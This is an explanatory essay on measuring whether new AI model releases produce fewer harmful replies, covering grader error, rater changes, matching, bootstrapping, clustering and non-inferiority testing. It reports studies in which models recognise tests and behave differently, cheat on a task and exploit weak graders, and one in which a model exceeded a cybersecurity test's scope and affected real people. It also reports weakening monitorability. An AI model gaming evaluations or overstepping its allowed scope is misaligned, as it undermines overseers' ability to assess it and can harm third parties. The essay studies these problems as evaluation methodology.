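Suppose 1% of each release's replies are harmful and the grader catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 2% of the old release's harmless replies and 7.5% of the new one's, perhaps because the new release writes longer answers in languages that the grader handles poorly. The measured rates are then 2.9% and 8.3%, a rise of 5.4 percentage points, even though both releases produce harmful replies at the same rate.

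Something like this may have happened to Gemini. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". But the July card contains the same sentence about false positives, so if false positives explain away the September rise, they also cast doubt on the July improvement. Reviewing flagged replies also can't reveal harmful ones the grader missed. A better check would have people grade a random sample of both models' replies, including unflagged ones, without knowing which model wrote them.

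A change in the scoring rule can reverse a comparison. HealthBench Hard tests how well models answer difficult health questions. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI began adjusting the scores for length in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant without the adjustment (21.3 versus 23.0) but higher with it (22.9 versus 21.6). OpenAI also rescored the earlier models, so readers can still compare the models within that card.

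In the same card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one called "hate". Suppose a model fails on 5% of hate prompts and 15% of harassment prompts. If the merged test has equal numbers of each, its rate is 10%, and someone who compares the "hate" rows in two cards will think the rate doubled. OpenAI also renamed its "violence" test "gore" without changing its contents. A reader looking for the old violence test could easily pick the row for violent illicit behaviour, which is a different test.

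The old model may have changed as well, because OpenAI takes its figures for earlier models from their latest versions. These can differ greatly from the versions first launched, as the updates to GPT-5.5 Instant showed. The latest version is the right comparison for deciding whether to switch models now, but measuring progress between launches requires the original.

### The same prompts with different raters

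The people who grade replies can also differ between releases. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Twenty-six red teamers (people who try to make models misbehave) wrote the prompts, half with images and half without. Raters scored every reply on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. Apparently nobody rated both, since the analysis includes 29 raters in total.

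The table gives the attack success rates from the paper's appendix and the share of ratings that were "moderately harmful" or worse, calculated from the published counts.

| Older → newer model | Attack success | At least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
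| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues report changes of +8 points for GPT, +10 for Claude, −7 for Pixtral and −5 for Qwen, which match the appendix. But the main text gives different rates for the older models. GPT-4o's rates there are 6.7% on prompts with images and 4.3% on text-only prompts, which would make GPT's increase about 21 points instead of 8.

The appendix is probably right. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had already reported success rates for the older models: 19% for GPT-4o, about 11% for Claude, 62% for Pixtral and 39% for Qwen. The counts of individual ratings match those figures and give 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, slightly above the appendix's 9%, so Claude's increase may have been about 8.5 points.

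The counts also suggest that an attack was scored as successful whenever a rater chose "mildly harmful" or worse. If the threshold is "moderately harmful" instead, GPT's rise of 8 points becomes a fall of 2.5, and Claude's rise shrinks to 2.5 points. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% of the total for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, so slightly stricter raters could have produced much of this increase.

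Another possible explanation is a difference in how the models refuse. Raters marked 63% of their scores for GPT-4o as flat refusals, such as "I can't help with that", compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 usually wrote a fuller reply, which gave raters more to object to. If this explains the difference in harm ratings, the model itself changed. Qwen's share of "mildly harmful" ratings fell slightly, which is also evidence against the new raters being stricter about everything. But Qwen Omni refused more often than its predecessor, so it may have given strict raters fewer borderline replies to mark down.

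Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows some raters to be stricter than others. It treats all 29 raters as random draws from the same pool, and its standard errors are about four times as large for comparisons between the two rounds as for comparisons among the older models. The larger standard errors account for the chance that the second group happened to include stricter people, but not for a systematic difference between the rounds, such as new training for raters or a shift in what people consider harmful.

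The simplest solution would be to have the 12 later raters score a sample of the older models' replies, which the researchers saved. If about 27% of their scores for GPT-4o were mildly harmful or worse, the change of raters would explain the rise. If the figure was still about 19%, the rise would be due to the model.

### Similar words with different meanings

Approximate matching assumes that two prompts with similar recorded characteristics are equally likely to lead to harm. News events can make this false. Until recently, someone who asked how to get around "super intelligence controls" was probably thinking of science fiction. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now works with a US counterpart called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*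 (2026). Now that the term is officially used for present-day AI, the same question may come from someone who wants to disable a chatbot's safeguards. A researcher who matches prompts on their wording would still pair the earlier question with the later one.

If two conversations are identical, the users' intentions can't affect the reply, because the model has no access to them. The model may receive other information that the archive lacks, such as the user's saved preferences. Intentions matter when they affect details of the conversation that the matching ignores.

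Suppose a researcher matches questions about poisons on topic, language and length, and finds that the harmful-output rate rose from 2% to 3%. Between the two releases, a poisoning was in the news, and more people began to ask how to avoid detection. Both releases give harmful replies to 1% of questions without this detail and 11% of questions with it, but nobody recorded it. If its share rose from 10% to 20%, the expected rates are:

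- Old release: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 11% = 2%
- New release: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 11% = 3%

The whole increase comes from the prompts, even though the researcher matched them.

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result. In this example, the detail became 10 percentage points more common and raises the failure rate by 10 points, which gives a false change of 10% × 10 = 1 point. A detail that raises the failure rate by only 5 points would have to become 20 percentage points more common to have the same effect.

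The researcher can compare the influence an unrecorded difference would need with that of the characteristics they did record. Suppose the most important of these is a jailbreak phrase, and failing to match on it would have shifted the result by 0.2 points. An unrecorded difference would need five times as much influence to explain the whole result. That makes a real change in the model more plausible, but an unrecorded difference could still be the explanation. A matched change of zero could also hide a real improvement if the new prompts were harder in some unrecorded way.

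Another check is to match conversations from the old release's first month with conversations from its last month. The model is the same in both, so if the developer didn't change the system prompt, any difference beyond chance shows how much the matching misses. Williams and colleagues note that conversations can change over time for reasons including world events, new applications and seasonal patterns. Harmful-output rates can vary considerably while a single release is in service, so a matched comparison of two months could easily find a difference.

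Running both releases on the same conversations avoids the problem, as long as the same people grade both sets of replies at about the same time. For example, Ford and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a paragraph to persuade a friend to support Trump, based on a meme about Elon Musk's support for him. A rater might consider a reply to it more harmful shortly before an election than a year after it.

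### Users who react to the release

So far, the prompts have differed for reasons unrelated to the release, but a release can also change the prompts, because users react to its replies. When a model refuses, some users give up and others rephrase the request. If a new release explains its refusals more clearly, it may also show users what to change in their requests.

Suppose 1,000 people each want something harmful. The new release gives it to them half as often per request, but more of the people it refuses try again:

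| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful reply to each request | 20% | 10% |
| Share of refused users who rephrase | 50% | 80% |
| Total requests | 1,667 | 3,571 |
| Users who eventually get a harmful reply | 333 | 357 |

If a is the chance of a harmful reply and r is the share of refused users who rephrase, the share who eventually get harmful help is a / [1 − (1 − a)r]. A test with fixed prompts would correctly show that the new release's rate of harmful replies is half the old one's, although slightly more people end up getting harmful help. If firmer refusals instead led only 20% of refused users to try again, about 122 people would get harmful help, and the test would understate the improvement.

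A developer comparing ways to train a model may want to know how each version responds to the same request. A regulator is more likely to care how many people get harmful help. To measure that number, the developer can assign users to the two releases at random and grade their whole conversations. The two groups may send different prompts, but only chance or the releases themselves can cause that difference.

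OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant with both simulated and real users. The simulated users respond to whatever the model writes, so GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant receive different messages as the conversation develops. In this test, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, though the rise was not statistically significant. With real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in this category, and it plans to investigate the disparity. Real users may have behaved differently from the simulated ones, which were deliberately adversarial, or the trial with real users may have been too small to detect a rare problem.

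Replaying recorded conversations has a related weakness, because every prefix after the first message contains replies by the old release. If the old release began an explicit story, the new one has to continue or break off a story it might never have started. If the old release refused a request and the user rephrased it, the new release gets the rephrased version, even if its own first answer would have satisfied the user. Williams and colleagues' measure of prefix shift therefore combines the effect of changes in what users want with the effect of another model's replies in the conversation.

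A researcher could partly separate these effects by looking only at opening messages. Replaying each release's conversations through the other would also help. If the new release does better on both sets of conversations, the result probably doesn't depend on which model wrote the earlier replies.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude, shows how hard it is to find the cause of a trend without such comparisons. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Claude confirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

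Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, they say the data don't support attributing the increase to any particular model version. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

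Either change could be an effect of the new models. Users decide whether to give feedback after reading a reply, so a release can affect which conversations enter the data. Users may also trust a more capable model more, and so ask it to make more of their personal decisions. The new models would then have contributed to the trend even if they answered every prompt as well as the old ones. Replaying the same conversation prefixes through models from before and after May 2025 would show whether the replies had become worse.

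### Tests that models recognise

Developers usually test a release to learn how it will behave with users, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified often came from students with homework or users trying out the model.

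These figures may not apply to ordinary tests of harmful requests. The study's traditional tests covered mathematics, coding, cheating and scheming. Prompts modelled on real conversations might be harder to recognise as tests. Models also don't necessarily reason about whether they are being tested unless asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of scheming-test runs, 1.2% of cheating-test runs and 0.018% of real conversations.

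More recent models seem to consider far more often that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't bias a matched difference if it affects both releases equally. But one release may react more strongly than the other, as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found with two versions of Claude Fable. The task in that study deliberately offered an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

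| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

Both releases had the same task and grading in each row, but telling the models about the benchmark doubled the matched difference. Even the 23-point difference may overstate the improvement in real use, since Fable 5.2 may have recognised the task as a test without being told. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. On a wider set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But peralice's impression was that the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about equally often.

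Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test had no significant effect, but correctly explaining what the test was measuring raised their scores substantially, and an incorrect explanation lowered them.

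This may help explain the change in Fable 5.2, because the added sentence revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. It also means recognising a test can bias a comparison in either direction. A new release that misidentifies a test's purpose could look less safe than its predecessor, even if it behaves better with users.

Developers don't usually publish enough to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how much this awareness contributed to any difference between the two models' audit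 results.

A release can also look safer because its misbehaviour is harder to detect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Suppose two releases both deceive users in 2% of conversations. If the grader catches 90% of the old release's deceptions but only 60% of the new one's, because the new model's reasoning reveals less, the measured rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2%.

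Developers can reduce test recognition by replaying real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for live ones. For artificial tests, developers can run both releases with and without obvious signs of a test, as in the Fable experiment. If the matched change is about the same either way, test recognition probably isn't responsible for it.

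The question of whether newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests arose after a cybersecurity test that UK AISI ran in July 2026. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

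Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the original incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test, as it had in the original incident, where the targets were real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

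That argument doesn't help interpret good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested. Running the old and new models on versions of the task with fewer signs of a test would help decide between these explanations.

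## How uncertain is a matched difference?

Even if all four assumptions hold, a matched change is only an estimate. Other prompts, or a second reply to each of the same prompts, would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% interval should show how different, but the standard formula for pairs covers only some of the sources of error:

| Source of error | What could have been different | In the standard interval? |
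|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Another sample from the same mix | Yes, if the prompts are unrelated |
| Randomness of replies | Another reply to the same prompt | Yes |
| Choice of matches | Another partner for the same prompt | No |
| Propensity score | Another estimate of the score | No |
| Grader's mistakes | Another label for the same reply | Random slips only |

Exact pairs avoid the errors from matches and propensity scores. Approximate matches have all five.

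### Bootstrapping a matched sample

The bootstrap seems an easy way to account for every source of uncertainty. It repeats the whole analysis on random samples of the data, each drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

However, Abadie and Imbens (2008) proved in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* that the standard bootstrap is generally invalid for nearest-neighbour matching with replacement, even with a single characteristic. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute this to the "extreme non-smoothness" of nearest-neighbour matching. If a prompt's best match disappears from the data, the prompt is matched to a different one, whose reply may have a different label.

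Suppose an archive of old prompts is so large that nearly every new prompt has a match of its own. A bootstrap sample omits any given old prompt with probability 1/e, or about 37%, so about that share of the new prompts get substitute matches. These substitutions add variation that the original estimate doesn't have. If all the randomness comes from the old release's replies, the bootstrap variance is 1 + 2/e ≈ 1.74 times the true variance, which makes the interval about 32% too wide. If the new prompts greatly outnumber the old ones, a similar calculation for matching on one characteristic gives a ratio of 0.83, which makes the interval about 9% too narrow. Collecting more data doesn't fix either error.

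Abadie and Imbens recommend either a variance formula from their earlier work or subsampling, which draws samples much smaller than the original data. In *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects*, Otsu and Rai (2015) offer a valid bootstrap that resamples residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes.

### Ramsahai's two points either side

Ramsahai used a different method for the French car policies, the "simple bootstrap" that Peter Austin and Dylan Small studied in 2014. The analyst draws 2,084 pairs at random with replacement from the 2,084 matched pairs, keeping each pair intact, then calculates the rate change and repeats the process. Austin and Small also tested a more complex version that resamples the original data, re-estimates the propensity score and matches again. In their simulations, the simple version came closer to the true variability.

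Austin and Small studied matching without replacement, which Ramsahai's code also uses, so Abadie and Imbens's result doesn't invalidate the intervals. But Austin and Small's simulations matched on the propensity score, and Ramsahai also applied the method to the Mahalanobis distance and the genetic search, where the evidence for it is weaker.

Ramsahai puts the uncertainty at about two points above and below each estimate, which is reasonable for the chance variation in premiums among pairs like these. That range doesn't include the choice of matching method, which moved the estimate between 5.7% and 6.6%, and it can't include the effect of unrecorded characteristics. The true uncertainty about the rate change is therefore probably larger than two points, but we can't tell how much larger from the published figures.

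The order of matching can matter too, because without replacement the first item matched gets the best partner. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* discusses earlier simulations in which the order had at most a modest effect, but warns that the effect may be larger in a single dataset. An analyst can check this easily by matching in a hundred random orders and publishing the range of estimates.

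Resampling pairs would be wrong for Ramsahai's small example, which used policies e and g twice each. The two pairs that contain e share one premium, so they aren't independent. If every policy's premium has the same variance, the variance of the matched average is proportional to the sum of the squared numbers of uses, here 6 × 1² + 2 × 2² = 14. Ten different policies would give 10, so reusing e and g makes the standard error about 18% larger. Resampling pairs would not account for this increase.

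Errors in the propensity score are harder to see. Scores of 0.60 and 0.63 are effectively equal if each has a standard error of 0.05, but clearly different if the standard error is 0.005. *Propensity score interval matching* (Pan and Bai, 2015) therefore calculates an interval for each score and matches items whose intervals overlap. For an archive of prompts, this would at least stop an analyst from treating tiny differences in score as meaningful.

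### Related prompts

The standard formula assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence, but test writers often produce many prompts from one idea. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought the usual statistical remedy to language-model tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates Miller's formula, in which s is the score on a prompt, s̄ is the average and the sum covers every pair of different prompts within the same cluster:

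SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If related prompts tend to fail together, the added terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between prompts in the same cluster is ρ, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a test contains 100 jailbreak stories in ten wordings each, and a release fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts. The ordinary standard error, which treats the prompts as independent, is 0.69 points. If outcomes for different wordings of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 1.62 points. If all ten wordings always get the same result, it is 2.18 points, the same as for a test with only 100 prompts. For a matched change, the calculation uses the difference between the two releases' outcomes on each prompt. If a story is hard for both releases, most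 of its effect cancels, so clustering may matter less for the change than for either release's rate.

The 2026 paper extends Miller's two-model formulas to several models at once, using a regression with a random effect for each cluster. The regression assumes the same degree of similarity within every cluster. Because Miller's formula doesn't make this assumption, the paper suggests comparing the two methods' results as a check.

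*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. Two of its tests have 180 prompts each, made up of six wordings of 30 questions, and Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit. A developer that reports only "180 prompts" makes the test look more precise than it is.

### Repeated replies

Asking each prompt several times reduces the noise from random replies but not the noise from the choice of prompts. With n unrelated prompts and k replies from each release to each prompt:

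variance of matched change = (variance between prompts + variance between replies / k) / n

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are risky. The old release fails on each of these 50% of the time and the new one 40% of the time. Neither fails on the rest, so their true failure rates are 5% and 4%. With one reply per prompt, the standard error of the change is 0.71 points, so a test would probably miss the one-point improvement. With ten replies per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.24 points. But if each release always failed or always succeeded on a given prompt, extra replies would not reduce the standard error.

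*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of noise in existing tests. On a set of 164 programming questions, it estimates the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points after averaging over many answers. Averaging is therefore a large improvement when it is hard to add questions to a test.

Ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts are not 10,000 independent results. In the example, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.22 points for the old release's 5% rate, when the correct figure is 0.50. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids the mistake by resampling each prompt together with all its replies.

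As a direct check, Kaplan recommends comparing a model with itself. Two samples of replies from the same release should differ only by chance, so the difference between them shows how much noise the whole procedure produces. Kaplan notes that the 2023 ChatGPT study came close to doing this. The study reported that when the same version was asked again, its answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

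### How much depends on the grader

The choice of grader can cause more uncertainty than the prompts and replies combined. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety test. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Across Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding prompts makes a confidence interval based on these errors more misleading, because the interval narrows around a figure that would be different with another grader.

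*CyclicJudge* (2026) found an even larger effect on a general test of chatbots, where differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score. Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the model's own replies. These results are compatible because Messing and *CyclicJudge* measured scores that could have come from any of several graders, while Kaplan measured changes using the same grader before and after. If a strict grader adds three points to both releases' rates, the matched change stays the same.

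Using one grader for both releases therefore removes much of this uncertainty, but not the part that depends on the reply, such as a grader's strictness about long answers. Messing found that using three graders and three versions of the prompt instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Far more repetition, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%.

### Correcting the grader's mistakes

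If people label a sample of the replies, a developer can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them. Let c be the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, and gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in c and f. With c = 90%, f = 2% and a measured rate of 2.88%, the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%.

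That uncertainty can be very large when harm is rare. Suppose people label 500 harmless replies, and the grader wrongly flags ten of them. The estimate of f is 2%, with a standard error of 0.63 points. Even with millions of graded replies and a perfectly known c, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.70 points, so the interval would run from zero to about 2.4%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labels. It would usually be better to have people read every flagged reply, to remove false positives, and a random sample of the rest, to look for missed harms.

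If c and f are the same for both releases, the true matched change is the measured change divided by c − f. An imperfect grader therefore makes the change look smaller than it is. A measured fall of 1.5 points would mean a true fall of 1.7 points.

But the error rates may differ, as in the earlier example where false positives alone produced a 5.4-point difference. Applying the old release's correction to both would raise it to 6.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same thing happens with real graders. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, with Mistral Large as the grader:

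| Estimate | Gemma's lead in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction turned a small lead into a very large deficit that appeared certain. The grader was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers, with c − f of about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them, giving the grader less weight when it is poor. This method got the direction right, but its interval still did not contain the true value.

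On mathematics questions, the grader's reliability did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still gave a false deficit of 8.9 points when the models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore treats c − f, and how much it differs between models, as warning signs that can't show a comparison is sound. A developer comparing two releases needs human labels for replies from both, and can't substitute labels from the previous release's tests for new ones.

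### Zero failures and rare harms

A test with no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 independent replies is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when r is 3 per 100,000, so the test can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. For n replies with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n. For 100,000 replies, a two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, 3.7 per 100,000.

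Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in its 80 runs of ODCV-Bench. Those runs came from only 40 scenarios, so Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 8.81% on its violation rate. Treating the runs as independent would have given 4.5%. Bootstrapping can't give a useful limit here, because every resample also has no violations and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Ratios are also unstable when counts are this low. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to each sample size. With this adjustment, zero cases in 200,000 replies gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. If the next release produces two cases in the same number of replies, those two replies raise the rate fivefold, to 1.25 per 100,000.

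Detecting a change between two rare rates, p₁ and p₂, takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, with few prompts on which both releases fail, each release needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in harmful replies per 100,000 | Replies needed from each release |
|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 47,000 |
| 10 to 5 | 471,000 |
| 10 to 8 | 3.5 million |
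| 1 to 0.5 | 4.7 million |

With 471,000 replies each, the old release would produce about 47 harmful ones and the new release about 24. With the 200,000 conversations that Williams and colleagues used for most releases, the chance of detecting this halving would be only about 45%.

Giving both releases the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, depending on how much their failures overlap. In the best case, the new release fails only on prompts where the old one also fails. All the disagreements then go in the same direction, and six are enough for significance. About 158,000 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding six. This assumes the releases respond consistently, which is unlikely for harms this rare.

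These numbers are also correct only if the grading is perfect. In 100,000 replies with ten harmful ones, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 harmless replies. Halving the number of harmful replies would barely change the total number of flags, so a developer studying rare harms has to check the flagged replies by hand.

### Testing many categories at once

A developer that tests enough categories is likely to find a statistically significant difference in at least one, even if nothing changed. With eight independent categories, as in the table for GPT-5.5 Instant, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 20 categories it is 64%.

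The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.00625 for eight tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/8, and declares the results with the k smallest p-values significant.

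Suppose the eight p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Without a correction, five are significant. Three remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and only one does under Holm or Bonferroni. *evalci* offers Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and applies them to every comparison so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to publish.

OpenAI marks the significant changes in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant but doesn't give the p-values, so readers can't apply a correction themselves. The increases in gore and sexual content appeared again when OpenAI reran the models in August, which is reassuring. If the prompts were the same, though, the rerun rules out chance in the replies but not in the choice of prompts.

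Williams and colleagues corrected for searching for several new kinds of misbehaviour at once. They assumed there would be at most ten and allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each, so the chance of missing any was at most 5%.

In safety testing, a strict correction makes real deteriorations easier to miss. Kaplan partly avoids this problem by testing in two stages. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and found the clearest changes in two, although the overall score hadn't changed. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. A developer could do the same by running a lenient first test, then using fresh prompts to retest the behaviours that seem to have changed.

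### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant comparable on hate because the rise in the harmful-output rate, from 9.6% to 17.3%, wasn't statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but 104 would fit both rates. If there were 104, and the new model alone failed on 14 of them and the old model alone on six, McNemar's test would give p = 0.12, and the 95% interval for the change would run from −0.6 to +16.0 points. That interval includes a slight improvement, but also a rise to two and a half times the old rate.

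The same card has a subtler example in its tests with images:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, harmful | GPT-5.5 Instant, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Extremism | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Erotic content | 0.0% | 1.0% |

All four rates rose with the new model, and their average went from 0.8% to 2.0%. OpenAI describes the new model as on par with the old one and says that the "minor regressions have low statistical significance". A single test on the combined results would have a better chance of detecting a general worsening than four separate tests. In OpenAI's test of gender bias, the measured bias rose by 40%, but OpenAI reports no meaningful difference because the models' intervals overlap. Li and colleagues showed that two intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero.

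To show that a release is no worse, a developer has to set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in the harmful-output rate that it is willing to accept. The new release passes if the whole interval for the matched change lies below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the possible results include:

| 95% interval for the change (points) | Significant difference? | Shown to be no worse, within the margin? |
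|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to +16.0 | No | No |
| −1.0 to +1.5 | No | Yes |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | Yes, an increase | Yes |
| +3.0 to +9.0 | Yes, an increase | No |

A test with few prompts will often find no significant difference, even when it can't show that the new release is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Requiring the developer to show this therefore gives them a reason to run more prompts. If the two releases are equally safe but their results differ on 20% of prompts, the developer needs about 3,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin.

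The margin has to suit the harm. A margin of 2 percentage points may be tolerable for a test built from difficult prompts, but in ordinary use it would let a harm rise from 5 per 100,000 replies to 2,005. A limit on the ratio, such as at most 1.25 times the old rate, makes more sense for ordinary use. The developer should also keep comparing new releases with a fixed older one. Otherwise, five successive releases could each pass while being 2 points worse than the last, leaving the fifth 10 points worse than the original.

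A developer can instead set a limit on the new release's own rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this kind that allows for the grader's mistakes. Suppose the limit is 5%, the grader has the error rates used above, and people have labelled 500 harmless and 100 harmful replies. The grader would flag 6.4% of replies from a release exactly at the limit. To allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates, the test requires that the grader flag less than about 5.4% of a sample of 100,000 replies.

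Passing such a test shows only that the release is no worse under the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has its own version of "no worse". For example, a developer that signs the code can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks were acceptable. To qualify, the developer must not foresee materially different risk scenarios or know of differences between the models that would be likely to increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the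 reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks, which measure potentially dangerous capabilities.

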